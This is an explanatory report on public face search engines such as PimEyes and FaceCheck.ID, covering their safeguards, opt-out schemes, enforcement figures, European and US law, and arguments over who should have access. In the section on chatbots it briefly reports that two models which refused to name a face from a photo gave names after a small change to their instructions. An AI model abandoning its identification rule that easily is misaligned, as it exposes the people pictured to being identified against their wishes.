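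In October, Blackburn (2025) wrote again to ask how PimEyes checks that users search only for themselves, and its owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, replied with enforcement figures. Biometric Update's *Pimeyes responds to US senator’s claims of enabling ICE doxing* reports that the company blocked 6,998 accounts and intercepted 7,414 searches from January 1 to November 1, 2025. Two years earlier, Gobronidze had put traffic at about 118,000 searches a day, according to Slashdot's *Face Search Engine PimEyes Blocks Searches of Children's Faces*. At that rate, users would have run about 36 million searches in those ten months, and PimEyes would have intercepted about one in 5,000. Nobody has published the share of searches that are for other people, but if it was only 1%, the company intercepted at most about 2% of those searches.

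Gobronidze also said that PimEyes itself had detected 99.92% of the cases in which it took action, so others reported only about 12 of the 14,424. That low number isn't reassuring, because people rarely learn that a stranger has searched for them. The company looks for signs such as automation and coordinated misuse, which one search for a stranger wouldn't show.

PimEyes's marketing also conflicts with its rule that users search only for their own faces. The company calls its service "available for everyone" and promotes it to private investigators, whose work is largely looking into other people. Its most expensive plan includes 500 alerts for new photos, far more than someone watching for their own face would need.

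### Caps, bans and blocked places

A daily cap prevents bulk searching but hardly affects an amateur with one face to identify. At 75 searches a day, the limit on PimEyes' cheapest plan, it would take more than three and a half years to search for 100,000 women, the number a Chinese programmer claimed to have identified on adult sites. But the middle plan allows 125 searches a day, and the top plan has no daily limit. The caps also seem to have become looser. AI Tools Journal, a weak source, listed 25 searches a day for both lower plans in 2024.

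PimEyes bans some heavy users. Gobronidze gave 1,000 searches a day as an example of excessive use, according to CPO Magazine. Demand for automated access rose sharply after the two Harvard students demonstrated their smart glasses. Biometric Update's *Republican senator targets overseas facial recognition site over ICE doxing* reports that PimEyes received 53 inquiries within a month about connecting other software to its search, compared with seven in the previous year. The same article says the company had blocked more than 150 accounts. PimEyes reported a much higher figure of 6,998 that November, so either enforcement grew greatly or the two figures measure different things.

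The company also restricts access by location. In 2023 Gobronidze told Allyn that PimEyes blocked 27 countries, including Iran, China and Russia, because their governments might use it against protesters. PimEyes also said that it offered no services in Illinois and had taken all possible technical measures to block data linked to the state's residents. In late April 2023, staff of the Cook County State's Attorney opened the site on a computer and a phone in Illinois, searched for three local public figures and one private citizen, all residents of the state, and found photos of all four. Even a working block on users in Illinois would not have stopped people elsewhere from searching for the state's residents, unless PimEyes also knew which of the billions of faces in its index belonged to them.

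PimEyes says it leaves social media out of its index. This probably protects people whose only photos are on their own accounts, but it doesn't protect someone whose photo is on an employer's staff page, like the man in Los Angeles.

### The block on children's faces

In October 2023 PimEyes announced that it had banned searches for minors. Its software estimates the age of the person in the uploaded photo and blocks the search if the estimate is that of a child. The New York Times tested this with a photo of the twins Mary-Kate and Ashley Olsen from their years as child stars. PimEyes blocked the search for the twin who faced the camera but allowed one for her sister, who was in profile, and returned dozens of other childhood photos with links.

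These results also show that PimEyes still had children's photos in its index and was screening only the uploaded photo. One photo is a very small test, and the detector may have improved since. Gobronidze said the detector worked well for children under 14 but had trouble with teenagers. Better software can't fully solve that problem, because people just under 18 look much like people just over it. A detector strict enough to catch nearly every 17-year-old would also reject photos of many young adults.

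FaceCheck.ID says it instead trained its AI not to index children's faces. If this worked, it would protect children better, because no search could bring up a photo that wasn't in the index. But the company gives no error rate for this on its home page.

### "Who's This Guy?"

FaceCheck.ID does not restrict users to searching for themselves. Its home page is headed "Find People Online by Photo" and, further down, invites visitors to check a stranger with the line "Who's This Guy?" It sells packages called "Rookie Sleuth" (50 searches) and "Private Eye" (133 searches). A disclaimer limits the service to "educational purposes" and forbids using it for decisions about someone's credit, job, insurance or tenancy, but a landlord can reject an applicant without mentioning the search.

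Biometric Update's *Facial recognition search engine claims 50K new photos of missing people* reports that FaceCheck.ID, unlike PimEyes, does not restrict bulk searches. FaceCheck.ID also offers an interface that lets other programs run searches automatically. This difference in rules matters little to an amateur investigator, since either service will search for a stranger's face.

Newer services leave the responsibility to the user. FaceSearch's *Terms of Service* (2026) prohib stalking and harassment and require users to have "the required rights and permissions", but do not specify what these are. The terms are more specific about free searches, which are limited to one introductory allowance per network, even for visitors who clear their cookies or switch browsers.

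### Why opting out is weak

To process an opt-out, a face search tool has to search for the person's face and hide the matches, so it needs a threshold for how similar a photo must be to count as a match. A strict threshold leaves some of the person's photos visible, as happened to Cher Scarlett, while a loose one also hides photos of strangers. PimEyes had nearly three billion faces in 2023, so at a false match rate of one in a million, each opt-out would hide about 3,000 photos of other people.

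PimEyes could instead refuse any search that uses a photo resembling someone who has opted out. This would also cover new photos, but the company would have to keep a code for each opted-out face, and false matches would become more common as the list grew. With a million people on the list and a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, about 63% of searches for people who had not opted out would wrongly match someone on it. A much stricter matching threshold would fix this but let through more searches for people on the list.

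Opting out also requires people to give sensitive information to a company they may distrust. Slashdot's *PimEyes 'Made a Public Rolodex of Our Faces'. Should You Opt Out?* quotes a 2024 article in which a Washington Post columnist described sending PimEyes a selfie and a copy of a driver's license. The Cook County State's Attorney found that PimEyes told people in its instructions to leave their name visible on the document, but told them in its privacy policy to hide everything except the photo. The office advised people to hide their names. PimEyes has made the process easier to find by adding a link on its home page. In 2022, people had to look through its privacy policy to find the free removal form, according to CPO Magazine.

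People have to opt out of every service separately, including ones they have never heard of. If someone opts out of nine services, the number Silverman surveyed, and each independently has a 90% chance of hiding a particular photo, all nine will hide it only 39% of the time. According to DeleteMe's *Is PimEyes Safe*, people who opt out of PimEyes can no longer use it to search for themselves, which makes it harder to notice when a new photo gets through.

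Getting the original page to delete a photo protects the person better, because the link then stops working for users of every service. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that PimEyes had handled nearly 582,000 takedown requests in the first half of 2025 and that 58% had succeeded, which leaves about 244,000 that had not.

### Companies that held the technology back

In 2011 Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, said face search was the one technology the company had built and decided to hold back, according to Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter whom Allyn interviewed. Schmidt worried about what a dictator, for example, might do with it. Hill said Meta, Facebook's parent company, had also developed a powerful version.

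Facebook used face recognition for years to suggest names for people in users' photos, but in 2021 it shut the system down and said it would delete the face data of more than a billion people. Meta has since brought the technology back for narrower purposes. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* describes using it to catch scam advertisements that misuse celebrities' faces and to verify users' identities.

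These decisions mattered because both companies have far more photos than a startup can easily collect. But the public got the technology anyway, because two graduates in Poland built PimEyes as a hobby. When a few large companies hold back, they also leave the market to firms that care less about their reputations. In 2023, most of the industry watchers Allyn described expected the large companies to give in eventually, as they had with chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

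Google was still limiting image searches for people in August 2025, at least partly. Its image search tool, Lens, often answered a reporter's searches with "Results for people are limited", according to Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos*. Google's AI Mode answered more often but made more mistakes. It identified the television anchor Jorge Ramos as Anderson Cooper, although the two men look quite different.

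### Chatbots that won't name a face

Chatbots that accept images can recognize some faces without a face index, because their training data included many labeled pictures of famous people. OpenAI limited this ability from the start. Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous* reports that the company said in 2023 it wasn't ready to release face recognition, partly because some places require consent to use biometric data. The Decoder reports that OpenAI disabled descriptions of people and blurred their faces during a trial of GPT-4's image feature.

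The companies' rules still differed in the summer of 2025. In one comparison of six models, those from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama from a photo, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic refused. Both models that refused gave some names after a small change to their instructions. But none of the six could name a private man whose portrait was easy to find online. Anthropic's documentation states that its model Claude "cannot be used to name people in images". *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a small 2026 test with photos of five public figures, found that Claude applied this rule unevenly. Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

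These rules matter less for a stranger in a viral video than they may seem to. A chatbot without a face index probably never learned that person's face, so it couldn't name them anyway. A chatbot that can read web pages can still help identify them after a face search engine has supplied the links, as the language model in the Harvard students' system did. A rule against naming faces also doesn't cover what caused trouble in Minneapolis, where Grok produced a face that people could attach to a name, without naming anyone itself.

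### Proof that the searcher is the person in the photo

PimEyes could enforce its self-search rule by asking each user for a short live video and comparing it with the photo they upload. Meta already compares a user's video selfie with the photos on their account. YouTube's likeness detection asks video makers for an identity document and a selfie video, then looks for AI-generated videos that use their face. PimEyes itself asks for a selfie and an identity document from people who want to opt out, but, as Blackburn pointed out, it doesn't make people prove who they are before they search.

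The check would compare only the user's face with the face in the photo, so at a false match rate of one in a million, a stranger's photo would almost never pass. It would have stopped the search in Los Angeles, the TikTok account that named strangers and the ICE List's searches. Users would not need to show an identity document, because the check only has to confirm that the two faces match.

It would also stop useful searches, such as Bellingcat's search for Daniela Klette or a search by someone who suspects that their online date is using another person's photos. A parent couldn't search for pictures of their child without an exception, which a stranger could falsely claim. An identical twin or someone with an AI-generated video could get past the check, and someone could force a partner to sit in front of the camera. If the company did collect documents, a leak like ClarityCheck's could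 expose names and addresses along with faces.

### Vetted users and logs

A service could admit only journalists, researchers and others who apply with a stated purpose. PimEyes did this on a small scale by exempting human rights groups working on children's issues from its block on minors. Vetting would keep out most people acting on a grudge or sudden anger while allowing work like the Epstein Photo Network. But someone would have to decide who counts as a journalist, and the volunteers who investigated the Capitol riot might not qualify. An approved user could also run searches for friends, as Dvach subscribers did for strangers.

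Approval doesn't make a match more reliable either. Clearview AI (2024) tells its police customers that results are "indicative and should not be considered definitive".

A service could use logs to see what its users do. It could keep the embedding of each probe and count how many different people an account has searched for. Someone who searches for 30 different people in a month is clearly not looking only for themselves, and an outside auditor could check whether the company acted on such searches. Such records can be useful. For example, an audit of the New Zealand police found that officers had used PimEyes and FaceCheck.ID hundreds of times, according to Biometric Update.

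However, these logs would record who was looking for whom, so a leak could expose a reporter's source. PimEyes promises to discard uploaded images, and FaceCheck.ID deletes search reports after 24 hours, according to Bellingcat. Those policies protect the people in the photos but leave an auditor with less to examine. An audit also needs the company's cooperation. Only three of the nine services that Silverman contacted answered the questionnaire, and a fourth replied by email.

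### Delays, stricter thresholds and warnings

After a shooting, a service could refuse for three days to search for faces from police photos and viral footage of the attack. In the cases described earlier where the timing is known, a denial or correction came within about three days, so a delay would allow time for accurate information to come out. But it would also hold up searches that could help find a dangerous suspect, and the service would need to recognize the pictures quickly and might miss edited frames. A delay wouldn't have helped in the many cases where the crowd matched faces by eye.

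A service could also raise its threshold. In the earlier example of 1,000 searches, suppose this cut the average number of strangers per search from 1 to 0.1 but lowered the chance of finding someone in the index from 90% to 60%. Users would then see 180 correct matches and 100 strangers, instead of 270 and 1,000. The share of correct matches would rise from 21% to 64%.

A high threshold helps only if the service shows no results when none meet it. In the same example, 700 of the 1,000 people aren't in the index, and about 630 of those searches would correctly end with "no reliable match". FaceCheck.ID shows results down to a score of 50, which it labels "Weak Match", and invites users to buy credits to see up to three times as many images. A company that charges for more results has little reason to show none. Stricter thresholds also wouldn't protect people like Scarlett, who are harmed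 by correct matches.

Warnings about AI-altered pictures would address the problem of searches that use invented jaws and sharpened faces. Gobronidze told Biometric Update that PimEyes doesn't reconstruct hidden parts of a face, but users can do that elsewhere before they upload the picture. A service could look for a generator's watermark or train software to detect altered faces. But screenshots and cropping can remove watermarks, and a detector will sometimes flag real photos. Users may also assume that a picture without a warning is genuine.

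### Services without limits

If one company turns people away, they can go to another. FaceSeek's *What you can do with a face search* offers to "put a name and profiles to a face", with free daily searches and no sign-up. Some users would give up instead, and a check that stops impulsive searches could still prevent a lot of harm. But those who switched might end up with a less accurate tool. When Lee investigated the Epstein photos, FaceCheck.ID gave many more false matches than PimEyes. A strict identity check at PimEyes alone could therefore protect people from being correctly identified while sending the most determined searchers to services more likely to return the wrong person.

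## What does the law forbid, and who can enforce it?

European law almost certainly forbids what PimEyes does, but no regulator has stopped it. People who publish a stranger's name are often easier to sue or prosecute than PimEyes. However, most of the laws that apply to them require proof of falsehood, carelessness or bad intent, and can usually be used only after the name is public. The United States has no national law on face search, so people there depend on a few state laws.

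### The company that builds the index

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans processing biometric data used to identify people unless they explicitly consent or another specific legal basis applies, and fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, according to PPC Land's *noyb sues Hamburg DPA as PimEyes keeps scanning faces unhindered*. An index of face embeddings appears to be this kind of data, and PimEyes can't ask billions of strangers for consent.

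In November 2022, PimEyes repeated its founders' defense, telling the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg that it can't assign its images to identifiable people, according to CEDPO's *Data Protection Weekly 51/2022* (2022). The argument is weak because the GDPR also covers people who can be identified indirectly, by means somebody is reasonably likely to use, such as opening the pages PimEyes links to.

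Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security cameras. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. According to the research service of the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, the ban applies when someone creates or expands such a database, scrapes without a specific target, and uses an AI system to do it. PimEyes seems to meet all three conditions, since it continually adds faces from across the web. Koever writes that the act very likely prohibits its technology.

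The ban may have gaps. A parliamentary question in the German Bundestag cites a January 2026 opinion by the research service that described some scenarios where building a database might be allowed. A company could also stop adding faces and argue that searching its old index does not create or expand a database. The GDPR would still apply to that index.

For more than a year, Germany had no authority in charge of enforcing the ban. Bundesgesetzblatt's *KI-Marktüberwachungs-und-Innovationsförderungs-Gesetz* (2026), the law published in July, gave the job to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. Koever reports that the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes by October. The agency can investigate without a complaint, but it would not say whether it had done so.

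In the United States, the strongest relevant law is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It requires private companies to get people's informed written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue without waiting for a regulator, and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If an index held the faces of a million Illinois residents, damages at the lower rate would total $1 billion.

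Clearview AI has already tried the defenses that a face search company would be most likely to raise. It argued that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts photographs, but the court distinguished the photo from the face geometry extracted from it, according to Cahoy in *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*. In a separate case, a judge rejected the company's claim that the First Amendment right to free speech shields its business from the law, according to the ACLU of Illinois. Clearview settled that case in 2022 and agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide.

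The Illinois law probably doesn't cover ordinary reverse image search. The social media company X uses software that turns each image into a code to recognize copies of known images. A federal court dismissed a suit over those codes in June 2024 because the plaintiff had not shown that the codes identified the people pictured, according to Inside Privacy's *Illinois Federal Court Dismisses BIPA Suit Against X*.

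Plaintiffs also have to show that a company took their own data. Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024) describes a man who said it was "virtually certain" that a huge image collection used to train an AI app included him. The court found this wasn't enough. Someone suing a face search engine could have better evidence, because a search for their own face may return pictures of them.

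A large US company can still face a lawsuit under the Illinois law. Rijo (2026) reports in *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* that on September 30, 2026, a judge refused to end a suit over the face data that Apple's Photos app creates. The judge held that data encrypted in the cloud still counts as Apple's, but removed one of the three groups of plaintiffs from the class action.

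### The cases against PimEyes

The Baden-Württemberg authority opened its case against PimEyes in May 2021. In its press release, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Gesichtserkennung* (2021), it warned of the loss of anonymity. The authority found PimEyes' reply unsatisfactory and began proceedings for a fine in December 2022. No fine seems to have followed. The chapter on fines in its next annual report, LfDI Baden-Württemberg's *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2023* (2024), lists four topics, including dashcams and the tracking of partners, but not PimEyes.

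According to PPC Land, the Hamburg authority received its complaint in 2020, said in an August 2022 call that it could not enforce a decision, and in October 2024 asked for documents from four years earlier. On November 7, 2025, it concluded that PimEyes had acted unlawfully and should have answered the complainant's requests for access and deletion. It then sent the company an "information letter" and took no further action, because PimEyes seemed to be in Dubai and didn't reply to inquiries.

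noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes* argues that the authority had other options. It could freeze PimEyes' funds in Europe, order the company's service providers to delete data, or act against its Georgian director personally. The first two look more promising to me than another letter would, since a subscription sold in euros has to pass through a payment company. But they would work only if the authority could find money or servers within its reach. If noyb wins its lawsuit, the authority will have to reconsider the complaint, which could still leave PimEyes running for years.

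Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, complained about PimEyes to the UK's Information Commissioner in November 2022 (Biometric Update, *Complaint filed against PimEyes in UK*). The regulator doesn't appear to have announced a decision.

In May 2023, Illinois residents filed a class action against PimEyes, its founders, its current owner and several related companies. They alleged that PimEyes collected their biometric data without written consent and had no public policy on storing and deleting it, according to AI Incident Database's *Illinois Residents File Class Action Lawsuit Against Facial Recognition Technology Companies*. There seems to be no public report of a ruling. The plaintiffs may struggle to bring a foreign company before an Illinois court. Law Street Media's *Biometric Privacy Class Action Against Canadian Wemagine.AI Rejected for Second Time* reports that a judge dismissed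 claims against the Canadian maker of an app that turns faces into cartoons because the court lacked jurisdiction over the company.

Despite all this, PimEyes' *Face Search And Reverse Image Search Engine*, the company's home page, still carries the label "GDPR Compliant".

### Clearview and the problem of distance

A large fine may achieve little if the company is abroad. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch fine "unlawful", "devoid of due process" and "unenforceable", according to Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024). He may be right that it is unenforceable, because US courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments. Biometric Update, citing Wired, reported in 2022 that Clearview had not deleted any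 faces in response to European fines.

The Dutch authority also warned companies in the Netherlands that using Clearview is illegal. A regulator can enforce the law against these customers much more easily than against Clearview itself, because they are within its reach. This approach would work less well against PimEyes, because many of its customers are private individuals the regulator can't readily identify.

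British courts are still deciding whether British law applies to Clearview. The Information Commissioner fined the company more than £7.5 million in 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal partly reversed that ruling in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal on October 19–21, 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). There was no sign of a judgment by early December.

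The GDPR applies to a company with no local office if its processing relates to monitoring the behavior of people in the territory. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It also argues that work for foreign police falls outside the law. The court's decision matters for PimEyes because the court is interpreting both the UK rules and the EU regulation they came from. PimEyes would find the police argument harder to use because it sells to anyone. But if the court decides that searching for a face isn't monitoring, PimEyes could use that reasoning too.

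Lawsuits have had more effect in the United States, where Clearview has its offices, though they haven't always done much for the people in its database. Clearview couldn't afford large cash payments, so one nationwide settlement offered the plaintiffs a 23% stake in the company. An appeals court has since vacated that deal, which gave most of the class comparatively "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*.

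### The person who searches

In Europe, a private search may be outside the GDPR. The regulation exempts "purely personal or household" activities, which probably covers someone who privately checks whether a date is using a stolen photo, but it doesn't cover a landlord checking a tenant. The exemption doesn't protect the search company either, because the regulation still applies to businesses that provide the means for household processing.

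The EU's top court has interpreted the household exemption narrowly. In Lindqvist (2003), it ruled that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer who put information about her colleagues on a website, because anyone online could read it. A searcher who posts a match therefore loses the exemption, and the post must meet the GDPR's rules on accuracy and on data about alleged crimes.

Sending a name privately to the police is easier to defend. CEDPO reports that a Bavarian court ruled in favor of two men who had photographed illegally parked cars and sent the pictures to the police, holding that this normally doesn't breach data protection law. The rulings weren't final at the time and involved ordinary photos, not biometric data, so it is less certain that a volunteer could lawfully run a face search before sending a tip.

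Regulators have fined individuals. Enforcement Tracker's entry *Police Officer* records a €3,500 fine in March 2025 for an officer who used a police database to rate women's beauty. The tracker lists 351 fines against individuals and private associations, about 12% of its 3,050 entries. But an amateur's search is much harder to trace than a search of a police database.

In the United States, running one search on a stranger is generally legal. The federal stalking law requires a course of conduct (at least two acts) and an intent to harm, harass or intimidate. The Illinois biometric law applies to individuals as well as companies, but a searcher receives photos and links, not the scan of the face. PimEyes' rule against searching for other people is part of its contract with the user, so the person searched for probably can't enforce it.

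### The person who publishes a name

Defamation law is the main remedy for a wrongful identification. In England, a statement can be defamatory even if it only hints at an accusation. In 2012, internet users wrongly linked the politician Lord McAlpine to child abuse. Sally Bercow, the wife of the House of Commons speaker, tweeted "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? *innocent face*". The High Court ruled in 2013 that the tweet was defamatory, and she settled.

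US law gives speakers more protection. A private person suing for defamation must usually prove that the statement was false and that the publisher was at least negligent. "He looks like the suspect" may count as an opinion, while "he is the suspect" is a factual claim. Suits against amateurs can succeed. In 2024 a federal judge in Idaho ruled that a TikTok user who relied on tarot cards had defamed a history professor by accusing her of murdering four students, and left the damages to a jury. Relying on a face match would be easier to defend, but it might still be negligent if the search company had warned that strangers can look alike.

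To win a lawsuit, a person accused online must first find out who posted their name. If thousands of people repeated the claim, each may have caused only a small part of the harm. Winning may also not bring much money if the person who posted the name has none.

A data protection claim is another option in Europe, because it doesn't require proof of damage to reputation. How useful it will be in Britain depends partly on *Michael Farley and 431 others (Respondents) v Paymaster (1836) Limited* (2026), a case before the UK Supreme Court. In it, 432 current and former police officers claim compensation because a company posted their pension statements to outdated addresses. The court will decide whether such claims must reach a threshold of seriousness. A high threshold would probably rule out claims by people whose faces were merely indexed, but not by someone who received death threats.

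Defamation law doesn't help a person who was identified correctly. Several newer laws cover doxing even when the information is true.

| Law | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| German Criminal Code, section 126a (2021) | Spreading personal data in a way that is suited, and evidently intended, to expose someone to certain crimes | Up to two years in prison, or three if the data wasn't publicly available |
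| Dutch Criminal Code, article 285d (2024) | Obtaining or spreading identifying data to frighten someone, cause them serious trouble or seriously hinder their work | Up to two years in prison |
| Illinois Civil Liability for Doxing Act (2024) | Publishing identifying information with intent to harm or harass, if it causes specified kinds of harm | The victim can sue for damages |

The Dutch law could apply before anyone publishes a name, because it also covers obtaining the data. But all three laws depend on intent, which is hard to prove for online crowds. Someone who names a supposed attacker can say they wanted justice, and each person who then sends abuse may have written only one message. The Illinois law exempts reporting suspected crimes to the police, as careful volunteer groups do.

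Journalists have some protection in Europe, and amateurs may share it. The GDPR requires EU countries to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression. The Buivids case in 2019 concerned a man who had filmed Latvian police officers in their station and put the video on YouTube. The EU's top court said he could count as a journalist, even though it wasn't his profession, if his only purpose was to inform the public. National courts still have to weigh the subject's privacy against the value of the information. Under that test, a careful report about a violent officer has a much better claim to protection than a TikTok video naming a concert cameraman.

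### US bills on naming immigration officers

Federal law already makes it a crime to publish a federal officer's home address or private phone number with intent to threaten, intimidate or incite violence, but it does not cover a name alone. In June 2025, Senator Blackburn, who later wrote to PimEyes about its service, introduced the Protecting Law Enforcement from Doxxing Act. The bill would make it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to publish a federal officer's name with intent to obstruct a criminal investigation or an immigration operation.

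Democratic senators proposed nearly the opposite. Their VISIBLE Act, introduced that July, would require immigration officers to display identification and would ban most face coverings. People would then have little reason to use AI to guess what is under a mask. Both bills went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in January 2027.

Blackburn's bill would probably face a constitutional challenge if it became law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that a Florida newspaper could not be held liable for printing a rape victim's name, which it had lawfully obtained from a police report. In 2010 a federal judge struck down a Florida law against publishing police officers' addresses and phone numbers. Blackburn's bill is narrower than that law because it requires intent to obstruct, so it might survive a challenge. But US courts strongly protect speech about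 officers' public work.

Even a valid US law would be hard to enforce against the ICE List, because its founder lives in the Netherlands. European law may be a bigger risk for him. The GDPR applies to people and organizations established in the EU even if the people they write about live elsewhere, so an American officer could in principle complain to the Dutch regulator. The result would probably depend on whether the site counts as journalism and on how carefully it checks the names.

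### Platforms and data brokers

In the United States, a federal law called Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. It also protects users who repeat someone else's post. New Hampshire's highest court ruled in 2022 that a teacher could not sue people who had retweeted a defamatory post about her. So a crowd can spread the wrong name to millions of people, while only the person who first wrote it faces a realistic risk of liability. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, but this rule doesn't cover names or ordinary portraits.

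EU law requires platforms to provide a way to report illegal content, and platforms can become liable if they know about such content and leave it up. The EU's top court went further in December 2025, in a case about a fake advertisement that used a woman's photos and phone number to offer sexual services. It held that the online marketplace hosting the advertisement was responsible under the GDPR and had to check advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them. It is unclear how far this applies to social networks, where checking every post in advance would be much harder.

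The GDPR requires data brokers to have a legal basis for processing personal data, but the United States has no general equivalent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed treating more brokers like credit agencies in 2024, then withdrew the proposal in May 2025. California lets residents ask all registered brokers to delete their data with a single request, and brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026. But the law exempts some public records, so an address from a property register may remain available. Deletion also takes weeks, and an angry crowd may find an address within hours.

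### Indiana's rule for police, and the public

An Indiana law addresses one of the main risks of a false match. Police who use face recognition to identify a suspect "may not conduct a lineup" without other evidence that the person committed the crime, according to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026). Argueta and colleagues, who ran the mock-witness experiment, write that such a law might have prevented many known wrongful arrests and that there is no federal equivalent. They date the law to 2026, but it took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025).

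A defendant can use a breach of the lineup rules to support a claim of misidentification, as BillTrack50 explains. That gives police a reason to comply. The wording may also cover some amateur searches, because it doesn't specify who must have used the software. If police know that a tip is based on a volunteer's PimEyes match, they could arguably need other evidence too.

People investigated by European police can also complain to a regulator that knows whom to hold responsible. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by epicenter.works, describes a case in which police compared a photo from a protest with more than 600,000 faces and then investigated an innocent person. The regulator ruled that the police had acted unlawfully.

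Indiana's police need evidence beyond a face match before they show a witness the photo, but these laws don't require a member of the public to find any before posting a match. Defamation law comes closest, since a court may later decide that relying on a face match alone was negligent, but a million people could already have seen the photo by then.

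## Should face search be open to all, restricted or banned?

The main arguments for public face search justify only a narrower service than the companies sell. Police use is open to the same main objections as public use, so those objections don't support banning only the public from it. Anyone can copy the software, but an index of billions of faces is harder to copy, which weakens the objection that controlling face search is futile.

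### The case for opening it to everyone

In early 2021 the people behind PimEyes told VICE that face recognition should be "available for everyone", not just for states, companies and people who can afford a private detective. They told Fortune (2021) that everyone has the right to find themselves online and defend themselves against scammers and identity thieves. The current owner, Giorgi Gobronidze, argues that the technology is more dangerous when only a small group has it.

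The right to find yourself is a good argument only for letting people search for their own faces. Gobronidze refuses to verify users because collecting more information about them would turn PimEyes into a "data accumulating monster". In *The user is the stalker, not the search engine*, he also says looking up a neighbor is "not a problem", which is hard to reconcile with a service meant for finding yourself.

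When the interviewer suggested that PimEyes would always help stalkers more than victims, Gobronidze conceded that this might be true in theory. In practice, he said, most of his users were women, and the company had gotten more than 10,000 images taken down, 90% of them revenge porn. He also said that people had committed "zero" crimes with PimEyes, because otherwise the police would have asked him for information. The lack of police requests is very weak evidence, since victims rarely know about a search.

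FaceCheck.ID's argument, by contrast, depends on searching for other people. It invites users to check a date or business partner against mugshots and pages about scammers. Some users will avoid danger this way. But an empty result may only mean that the person isn't in the index, and someone whose face appears on a scammer page may be an innocent person whose photos the scammer stole.

Activists want to identify officials who hide their names. In 2020, police leaders in Portland, Oregon, let officers tape over their name tags during protests. Christopher Howell, a local protester, began building a tool to recognize them. "Knowing who the officers are seems like a baseline," he said in The New York Times' *Activists Turn Facial Recognition Tools Against the Police* (2020). Human Rights Watch (2025) takes the same view of masked federal agents, saying officers "must be identifiable to be accountable".

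That principle is sound, but applying it doesn't require an index of everybody. 404 Media's *‘FuckLAPD.com’ Lets Anyone Use Facial Recognition to Instantly Identify Cops* describes a site by the artist Kyle McDonald that searches just over 9,000 headshots of Los Angeles police officers, which he got through public records requests. With a false match rate of one in a million, about one search in 110 would return a wrong officer, while each search of a billion faces would return about 1,000 wrong people. A stalker can't use the site to identify a stranger unless she is one of those officers. The site can still mislead someone who uploads a photo of a federal agent, because any match would be wrong.

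### Does equal access give equal power?

Andrew Maximov, a technologist from Belarus who made a video about digitally unmasking its police, told The New York Times that now "the little guys can do it to the big guys." The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008) had already argued in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* that access to the same information doesn't make people equal. He compared a person's existing power to an exponent applied to what they learn. If two people each go from one unit of information to two, the value of that information rises from 1 to 2 for the person with a power of 1, but from 1 to 8 for the person with a power of 3. Nobody can measure these exponents, but they illustrate how equal access can widen a gap in power.

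In US immigration enforcement, for example, someone who photographs an agent and searches for the face may find a LinkedIn page. The agent can detain that person and can also photograph them with Mobile Fortify, an app that searches passport, visa and border records. A woman filming agents in Maine asked why they were recording her face and license plate, and one answered, "we have a nice little database" (WYSU, 2026). The acting head of ICE denied that there was a database of protesters. One couple told NPR (2026) about a phone call warning that people like them were being put on a "domestic terrorist watch list". The Department of Homeland Security declined to comment on their account.

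Schneier would force openness on government but not on ordinary people. The writer David Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, asks who would decide who counts as a dangerous elite, and expects elites to write the exceptions for themselves. He also thinks citizens can make up for their weakness by organizing, as the Sedition Hunters did.

Brin's defense of openness may not apply to face search, though. He compares an open society to a restaurant, where people rarely eavesdrop because other diners would notice. But people usually can't tell when someone searches for their face. PimEyes was also secretive about itself, and its unnamed director told The Washington Post, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, that "staying completely anonymous is very important to us".

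Giving everyone access to face search favors people who keep their own faces hidden. A person accused by thousands of anonymous accounts can buy the same subscription as the accusers, but has no photos of them to upload.

### Police only, or vetted users

Senator Marsha Blackburn opposes the public's use of face recognition to identify ICE officials but supports police use, her spokesperson told Ng. She warned that naming agents could expose them to criminal gangs. The danger is plausible, and the ICE List's founder, Dominick Skinner, acknowledges that a name is enough to find an officer's personal data. But restricting the technology to police would leave it with agencies whose officers cover their faces.

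Restricting face search to law enforcement wouldn't ensure accuracy. Mother Jones (2026) describes a man whom officers scanned with Mobile Fortify. By his account, the app returned the profile of someone named "Ali". The officers tried again, couldn't identify him and left. The Department of Homeland Security has not published the app's error rate.

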